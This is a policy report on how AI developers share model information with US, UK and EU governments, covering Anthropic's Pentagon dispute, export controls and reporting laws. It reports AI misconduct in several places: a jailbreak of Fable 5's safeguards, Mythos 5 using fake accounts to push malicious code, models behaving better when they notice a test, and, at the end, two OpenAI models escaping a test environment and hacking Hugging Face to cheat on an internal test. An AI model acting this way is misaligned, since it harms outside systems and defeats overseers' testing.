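- An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael saw this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.
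- Government lawyers repeatedly mentioned an incident in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court file linked the executive's question to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and named the contractor as Palantir.

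The Pentagon didn't need a leak to use any of this information. A limit on how the government could use what Anthropic shared would have protected the company only if it had covered remarks made in negotiations as well as documents.

These were commercial negotiations, not safety tests, and any customer is entitled to judge a supplier by what it says in them. There is no sign that the Pentagon used the US institute's findings against Anthropic. But a developer's lawyers could easily conclude that speaking frankly during safety testing is risky too. If an offer to make exceptions can be treated as evidence that a company wants to control the military, an engineer's frank remark about a model's unpredictable behaviour might also be used against the company.

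### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Designation under section 3252 of the military code | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
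| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Who or what creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access its deployed models. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was "trust", and officials had based their distrust largely on the company's public criticism. Lin saw several signs that they did not really fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote,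 "I think we are very close here."

The judges in Washington applied a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a way to switch Claude off remotely, the company shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate, deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat.

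The Washington ruling is probably more important for other developers. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon might see a developer's ability to change its model's behaviour as a supply-chain risk, and all the other developers have that ability because they retrain their models. The ruling could even affect safety work, since a developer may retrain its model after the US institute finds a flaw in a safeguard.

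On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

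### Sharing after the designation

The government interrupted some of its work with Anthropic. Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began dropping Claude within days of Trump's order, and several offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products in early March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear misuse, told its teams to pause any work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether these orders covered the classifier. If they did, a dispute over military contracts would have disrupted one of the few projects in which officials' knowledge of weapons directly improved a company's safeguards.

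Anthropic kept sharing information with the government. Before it let outside organisations use Mythos in April, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It later gave government partners access, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using the model. The US institute kept its partnership with Anthropic on renegotiated terms and signed agreements with three more developers in May.

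Lin's March ruling partly explains this, because it suspended Trump's order and let civilian agencies work with the company again. But the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. MeriTalk reported Michael's explanation that powerful cyber models were "sort of a different category" because officials were studying what the models could do.

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified settings. It sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he had rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks.

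The designation did not scare rivals away, but those agreements don't show whether the rivals trusted the Pentagon, wanted Anthropic's business or feared the same treatment. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared such treatment. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. Even if a company signs an agreement, its staff may become more careful about what they say to officials.

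### Changes at the top of the US institute

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the US institute, but replaced him within days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded. But according to MeriTalk's later summary, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

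Burns had recently worked for one developer and would have overseen tests of its rivals, which was a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. But the department could have dealt with that conflict before choosing him. Since his removal came less than two months after the designation, a developer could reasonably suspect that his links to a company out of political favour had counted against him.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, simply named him the next director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

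That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees might tone down the institute's findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News. Others thought a closer link to Trump could bring the institute more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

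The two sides argued mainly about whether the public could rely on the institute, but a developer might have different concerns. A company on good terms with the White House could welcome an examiner that softened its results, while one that had quarrelled with the White House would have more to fear, because an adviser involved in the quarrel might read its test results.

None of these changes visibly stopped companies from sharing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with the institute about two weeks after Burns's removal became public. Developers also attended the briefing on the August framework a few weeks after Fall's departure. It is too early to judge the effect of the White House link. Because the institute has stopped publishing results, outsiders might not notice if companies began to share less with it.

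### The June 2026 directive

Relations between Anthropic and the White House had improved by May, but a new dispute was already developing. The White House had learned that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and it threatened export controls. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a person close to Anthropic says that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened.

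Anthropic then released Fable 5, which used the same technology as its more restricted Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who got past those safeguards might get access to abilities that Anthropic was trying to keep from the public.

On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its researchers had found a jailbreak. Officials worried that China might use it, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

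The next day, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic described these events that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

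The two sides disagree about what went wrong:

| Question | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government agreed to the release? | Yes, it gave explicit approval for Fable 5 | The company failed to "honor" the June executive order |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Narrow; it exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find | Serious enough to threaten national security |
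| Did Anthropic know about the danger? | It had said openly that no safeguard was perfect | It knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway |
| How did it respond to the warning? | It did not refuse to fix the problem, according to a person close to the company | It insisted at first that there was no real issue, according to a person familiar with officials' thinking |

Both accounts of the release could be partly true. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 only ten days earlier, and its voluntary review framework did not exist until August. No office could have given formal clearance under the order, and Anthropic could hardly have broken a legal duty under it. Any approval must have been informal. The officials who tested Fable may have approved the release while others in the administration expected more from the company.

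Several offices were also competing for control. Bessent took Amazon's call, Lutnick signed the letter, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Approval from one office may have meant little to the others.

Outside opinion on the jailbreak mostly favoured Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS News that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Without the report, the public can't check whether the experts were right. Officials may also have known something about Chinese interest in the models that the experts did not.

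The official's complaint that Anthropic knew about the danger is especially relevant to information sharing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that someone would probably find a general way past its safeguards eventually. If the official meant that warning, Anthropic's honesty about a limitation was used against it. But the official may have meant that Anthropic knew about a particular jailbreak.

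Anthropic had also let American officials, the UK institute and others test Fable's safeguards before its release, and they had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past them. That cooperation did not protect the company when Amazon supplied a new finding. Officials also shared little in return. According to Anthropic, their letter gave no details of the concern and they offered only verbal evidence, so the company had to work out for itself which report had led to the order. That would have made the problem harder to fix.

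### How access came back

Officials arranged for three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, to meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Fall was also holding technical meetings in Washington that week. Around 23 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

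Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic added new classifiers designed to block jailbreaks, according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email. Officials could therefore argue that their pressure had made the model safer, while Anthropic could argue that it would have made the same changes if someone had simply sent it the report.

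The effects reached OpenAI, which officials also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic kept dealing with the administration, commenting on a draft of the August framework and joining the voluntary commitment that followed in September. It also called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic therefore accepted that officials should have some power, but objected to how they had used it.

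### What a company might now report

Harsh treatment may lead companies to report fewer weaknesses, but keeping quiet is also risky because someone else may tell the government first, as Amazon did.

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak in its own model. It thinks there is a 10% chance that officials will restrict the model if it reports the problem itself, and a 50% chance if they hear about it from someone else. Ignoring other considerations, the developer should report the jailbreak if the chance of someone else reporting it is above 20%, because the risk from staying silent is then more than 10% (20% of 50%).

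These numbers are invented, but they suggest that fear could affect different kinds of information in opposite ways. Outsiders can find a jailbreak by using the public model, so a frightened company has good reason to report it first. They are much less likely to discover that a checkpoint behaved strangely in training or that managers overruled a safety team. If there were a 2% chance that someone else would report such a fact, the developer in this example would not disclose it. Officials might then receive more jailbreak reports and conclude that companies had become more open, even though officials were learning less about what happens inside them.

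### Was trust lost, and did it matter?

The government and AI companies may have lost trust in each other since February 2026. There is plenty of evidence that the government did. Its lawyers told a court that it could not trust Anthropic, and after the June dispute an administration official told Axios, "They screwed us." The evidence that companies lost trust in the government is weaker. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but continued to brief officials, and it said the June directive was probably a misunderstanding. If distrust did make companies less candid, they would probably first change what they volunteered, which the public can't see.

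Alternatively, sharing may never have depended much on trust. Companies may cooperate because they want contracts, help with their safeguards or protection from penalties. This fits two events. Companies rushed to work with the Pentagon after it had punished one of their rivals, and the NSA used a model from a supplier that its own department had banned. But the explanation is hard to test, because whatever a company shares, someone can usually think of a benefit that might have persuaded it.

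Anthropic may also have kept trusting the government's technical staff after it lost trust in political leaders. Government testers worked on Fable 5's safeguards while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and technical meetings helped end the June dispute. However, Anthropic's best products were offline, so it would have wanted those meetings even if it had distrusted everyone there. Trusting the staff is also less useful to a company if political leaders can see what the staff learn or if the staff leave, and the institute has had departures and two changes of director.

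Future events could help to separate these explanations, because each leads to different expectations.

| What to look at | If companies lost trust | If sharing never depended on trust | If trust in technical staff survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that companies volunteered before and after the disputes | Fewer of all kinds, especially from Anthropic | More or fewer, depending on what the company gains by reporting | As many to the institute's staff, fewer to political offices |
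| Closer White House supervision of the institute | A further fall in sharing | No change unless benefits or penalties change | A sharp fall, even if benefits and penalties stay the same |
| New agreements | Companies ask for use limits that bind the whole government | Companies bargain mainly over speed, contracts and penalties | Companies ask to keep their information with the testers |
| A final court victory for Anthropic | More sharing, as companies feel safer | Less sharing, if fear of penalties was the main motive | Little change |

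On the present evidence, the government's need for information and the pressure on companies explain most of its publicly known access. The American government wanted to understand the strongest cyber models, and companies had a lot to lose by refusing. Trust in particular testers may still explain why some exchanges are more detailed than others, but the recent disputes provide very little evidence about that. Testing this would require at least a yearly count of the weaknesses each company volunteered, broken down by the office that received them. Neither the companies nor the US institute has published one.

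## When information passes to an allied government

A developer that shares a secret with its own government also has to consider whether that government will pass it to allies. Onward sharing means passing information received from a company to another agency or government. Suppose a developer trusts the UK institute with a list of weak safeguards but doesn't want the US Commerce Department, which can restrict its exports, to see it. If the institute forwards the list to the US government, the developer faces a risk it tried to avoid.

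Even if a developer is happy for both governments to test its model, one of them may object to the other seeing it.

| How a second government gets the information | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives it to both governments | The company | The joint tests of late 2024 |
| The first government passes it on | The first government, unless it promised to ask the company | The UK institute's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it sent to its American counterpart in 2024 |
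| The second government demands it by law | The second government | The European Union's AI Act |

Only the middle row is onward sharing in the strict sense, but the most serious public dispute so far was about the first row. In autumn 2026, the White House asked American companies not to give their new models directly to British testers.

### Originator control

Intelligence services follow a rule called originator control, under which whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may receive it. If the CIA gives a report to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, MI5 has to ask before showing it to the French. The rule exists mainly to protect sources. A harmless-looking detail may reveal the source, and often only the supplier knows which details are dangerous.

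Intelligence services obey the rule because they want to keep receiving intelligence, but courts don't have that incentive. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs about American mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The paragraphs summarised intelligence that the United States had given Britain in confidence. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would break the rule and that Washington might share less as a result. The judges ordered publication partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament later stopped courts from ordering disclosure of intelligence material in that type of case.

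Sharing without conditions can also do great harm even if nothing becomes public. In 2002 Canadian police gave American agencies their files from a terrorism investigation without the usual written restrictions. The files included inaccurate claims about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer. American officials detained him in New York and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry concluded that the American officials had very likely relied on the police information. Written restrictions would have required them to ask before using it that way, though this might not have stopped them.

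No public rule gives AI developers this kind of control. The three published British memoranda don't mention onward sharing, so any promise to consult the company first would be in an unpublished document. The US Trade Secrets Act also doesn't apply to a British official who received a company's secret from the US government.

An access agreement could copy the intelligence rule, but it would have to settle who the originator is. If British testers discover a jailbreak in Anthropic's model and write the report, the ordinary rule would give the British government control of it. Anthropic would want a clause treating findings about its model as its own information. Officials would want an exception for emergencies, since few people would expect them to wait for a company's permission before warning an ally about an attack on its hospitals. The agreement could let them send the warning immediately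 and tell the company afterwards.

### The request to withhold models

By September 2026 the White House was influencing who could use the strongest American models. In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

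On 1 September, Anthropic released its next model as Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any the company had released. METR had tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, but the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out before a release. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

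British testers could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but its safeguards would have hidden some of the abilities they most wanted to measure.

When the story broke on 9 September, the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the company had not explained the decision or linked it to the institute's July findings about Mythos 5. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) mentioned fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

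On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

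A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official's second reason was that "they're American companies and this has been our policy" for every new frontier model. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Neither company would comment on the request.

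On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher, 2026). The newspaper also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again, although Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

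### Did the request cause the withholding?

Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the newspaper reports don't establish whether the request came before the withholding. The withholding became public on 9 September and the request on 24 September.

The official's remark that this "has been our policy" suggests that the White House made such requests before September. Anthropic's statement that it was working with the government on access for international partners is consistent with this. But the UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Jones reports that OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so American officials are unlikely to have overlooked it. They may have finished reviewing it by then, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed. American pressure is still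 the most likely explanation for Anthropic's decision, but the company may also have had doubts about the institute's containment after the July incident.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, but it is unclear to what extent OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

The reversal allowed companies to share their models again but did not require them to. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's report on the model's capabilities. It is uncertain whether British testers also had the model before its release, so the October report alone is not good evidence that the old arrangement has resumed.

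### Why Washington might want to go first

A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find some in American power grids and government networks. If the US government gets the model first, it can look for those flaws and start repairing them before anyone else knows. Sharing the model with even a friendly government adds risk, because every extra copy of a reduced-safeguard version, and every extra login to one, gives thieves another target. The July incident had also recently shown that the UK institute's containment could fail. The American official didn't mention it, but a cautious official could reasonably have had it in mind. On 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal, the institute announced that it had made its repairs, though no public evidence connects the two events.

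This argument is strongest for a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1. But Kelly connected the September request to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which went on sale two days before Politico's story. Once customers could use those models, keeping them from British testers did little to protect American systems, unless officials were worried about versions with the safeguards removed.

A head start is also less useful when both countries run the same software. If an American agency finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft normally has to issue a patch, which protects British hospitals too. If the agency delays telling Microsoft, the hospitals stay exposed longer. So the US has the clearest reason to go first when the flaw is in a system that only its government uses.

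According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, by then the UK institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding the models from one ally's testers removes a fairly small part of the danger.

### Why Britain wants dependable access

British banks and hospitals are exposed to the same models as American ones, wherever the developer is based. Jones reports that the original Mythos led finance ministers and central bankers to hold crisis meetings. If a government learns what such a model can do only after its launch, it has no time to warn anyone.

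A second set of testers may also catch what the first missed. After the July incident, Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test may not behave well for customers. Without an outside tester, the public would probably have heard only the company's explanation. American tests can't easily replace British ones because the US institute has stopped publishing its reports on particular models.

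Letting the Americans test first need not prevent British testing, but it could leave very little time for it. Suppose a developer submits a finished model 14 days before launch and the American review takes ten. British testers would then have four days instead of the 14 they would have if both countries started together. The August 2026 framework's preference for nearly finished models makes the problem worse. Setting a fixed limit on the American review, or letting the British start at the same time on an agreed secure system, would serve both governments better than a request with no public end date.

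Britain's case is weaker if it rests on a right to access. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's memorandum with the British government promises access before release, so, judging by the published texts, neither company would have broken a promise by doing what the White House asked. Google DeepMind would have found a similar request harder to reconcile with its promise of priority access.

### Trust in one government, pressure from another

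The autumn dispute could have happened even if both companies had trusted the UK institute completely. In the earlier calculation, a company gained G if the recipient kept its word and lost L if it didn't. If the company's home government also imposes a loss, S, whenever the company shares with the ally, the company should share when the chance of betrayal is below (G − S)/(G + L).

With a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 990, the threshold is 1% when the home government doesn't mind. If the company loses 4 from that government's displeasure, the threshold falls to 0.6%. If it loses 10, the threshold is zero, and no improvement in British security or discretion could persuade the company to share.

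Anthropic had good reason to think that refusing the government's September request would have serious consequences. The June export controls on its models applied to all foreign nationals, so they would have covered British testers too. The September request was apparently not an order, but the government had recently shown that it could harm a company that displeased it.

A binding contract with Britain might have helped, mainly by making quiet pressure harder to apply, and the companies could have benefited too. A developer with a legal duty to provide a model can tell the White House that it isn't free to agree to an informal request. Officials would then have to drop the matter or issue a formal order, which the company could challenge in court and journalists could ask about. The contract wouldn't override such an order, and a sensible company would insist on an exception for formal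 orders.

Narayan's lobbying apparently achieved what the memoranda could not. But no published document records the new American position, so the same office could make the same request about the next model. The UK institute can't easily plan its tests or hire people to do them when its permission is this uncertain.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union relies on law to get information from developers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including American developers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the law's threshold for systemic risk, and provide technical documentation on request. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15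 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. It commits them to sending the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models, and to reporting serious incidents. An American request to withhold such a report would put them in a much harder position than the September request did, because obeying it could lead to a fine.

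The EU's rights generally apply only if the company offers the model in the EU, so a version limited to American organisations might fall outside them. The Act also doesn't give the AI Office a routine period of testing before each release, although the UK institute had often received one without a law requiring it. Under the Act's public rule on onward sharing, the Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the company that supplied the information cannot veto the exchange.

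## Whether sharing should rest on trust or on law

The European Union can fine a developer that withholds required information about its models, while American and British testers usually have to ask for such information. A government can use both methods, requiring companies by law to report some facts and leaving them free to volunteer others. But defenders of voluntary, confidential sharing argue that governments would lose much of what they now learn if they made sharing compulsory.

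### The case for voluntary sharing

Companies probably disclose more when disclosure can't hurt them. If an engineer expects that reporting a weakness will lead only to a repair, she has no reason to play the weakness down. OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the two institutes in 2025 fits this view, because both companies explained their safeguards in detail and then fixed what the testers found.

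The drawback of relying on trust is that a company can stop sharing when it suits. Google gave the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, and Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A company has the most reason to hold back a model when it expects a bad result or is racing a rival to launch, which is also when the public has the most reason to want the model tested.

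A law can make a company supply a model, but good testing also takes help that no court could order, such as an engineer mentioning that a safeguard tends to fail in long conversations. However, testers who depend on an engineer's goodwill may soften their findings to keep it.

Defenders also argue that rules lag behind the technology. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Khan pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Officials and companies can revise a voluntary arrangement quickly, but if they do so in secret, the public can't judge whether the change made anyone safer.

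### The halt on published evaluations

In June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the US institute to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, publication was paused while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The pause followed growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The institute could still test models and work with other agencies.

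Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and that the institute's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

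Security is a good reason to withhold some of the material. Nobody should publish a transcript in which a model explains how to break into a power company's network. But the institute's 2024 reports on Claude and o1 gave only the percentage of tasks each model solved, not the solutions, and an attacker could do little with that. Security is an even weaker reason for secrecy about DeepSeek's open-weight models, which attackers can download and test themselves.

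The halt is also weak evidence about whether companies need silence in return for access. No developer is publicly known to have asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger institute a week earlier. The institute still wasn't publishing in November, three months after officials finished the framework that the order required.

### The unpublished framework

The administration also decided not to publish the August 2026 framework. Forlini could not establish whether officials did this to protect national security, to avoid outside comment or for another reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

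Nolan reported that critics with very different politics disliked it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, worried that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency in charge because the public could see and question its work.

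Some smaller developers of open-weight models, which the framework excludes, fear that buyers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. They don't know whether they could submit a model for review anyway. The exclusion might also help them by sparing them a review of up to 30 days. They can't plan for either outcome without seeing the framework's text.

Officials have a plausible reason to keep the cyber threshold secret, because publishing it could reveal which attacks worry them most. That reason doesn't apply to rules about which offices review a model or what they may do with the results. A foreign spy would gain little from reading the limits on how results may be used, and officials would find those limits harder to abandon if they were published.

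### Capture

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials rely on the companies for drafts, data and expert staff.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly circulated an early version of the safety commitments that his company and five others signed with the White House in September 2026. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball also quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs as saying after the signing that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Companies therefore helped write the commitments and will help decide what they mean.

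Experts also move between developers and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to applying California's frontier AI law, had thirteen authors. One has since joined Anthropic, and another works at the state office that receives incident reports. An adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. This shows how few people have the necessary knowledge, though it does not show that the guide is biased.

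No public evidence shows that either institute has softened a finding to please a developer. The UK institute named Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its account of the July incident even though it depended on Anthropic for access. The American institute has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders could hardly tell if it softened them.

Even if the law required companies to cooperate, they could still influence the agency that evaluates them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the US institute would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. The institute could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could release the model anyway. It would also develop some of its measurements with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill.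 The usual American safeguard is to make agencies publish proposed rules, accept comments and give reasons for changes, which makes influence easier to see but slows rulemaking.

### The American reporting duty of 2024

The United States has tried requiring developers to share information by law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. From late January 2024, the Commerce Department was to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

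In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports and answers to follow-up questions within 30 days. Under the Act, someone who wilfully ignores such a duty can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. A duty based on an executive order is therefore about as easy to undo as an official's promise. The fixed threshold was another weakness, because few if any models on the market in early 2024 had passed it. The government didn't publish the reports, so we can't tell whether the duty made companies more candid.

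### What state and European laws require

Newer laws rest on statutes, which are harder to undo.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, and assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent dangers, an authority such as the police | 15 days for most incidents; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; assessments usually every three months | $1 million per violation |
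| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Serious incidents, and models that meet the threshold for systemic risk | The AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm; models within two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

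The two state laws also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The regular assessments under California's law cover models a company uses only internally. Most of the access agreements miss these models because they tie testing to a release. But the company writes the assessment itself, and the state doesn't get to test the model.

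New York passed a law that differed from California's and then planned to rewrite it largely to match, CalMatters (2025) reported. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, likewise covers safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Unlike the other two states' laws, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

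### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the first big incident after it came into force. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly covers incidents that injure or kill someone, or that amount to a catastrophe, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

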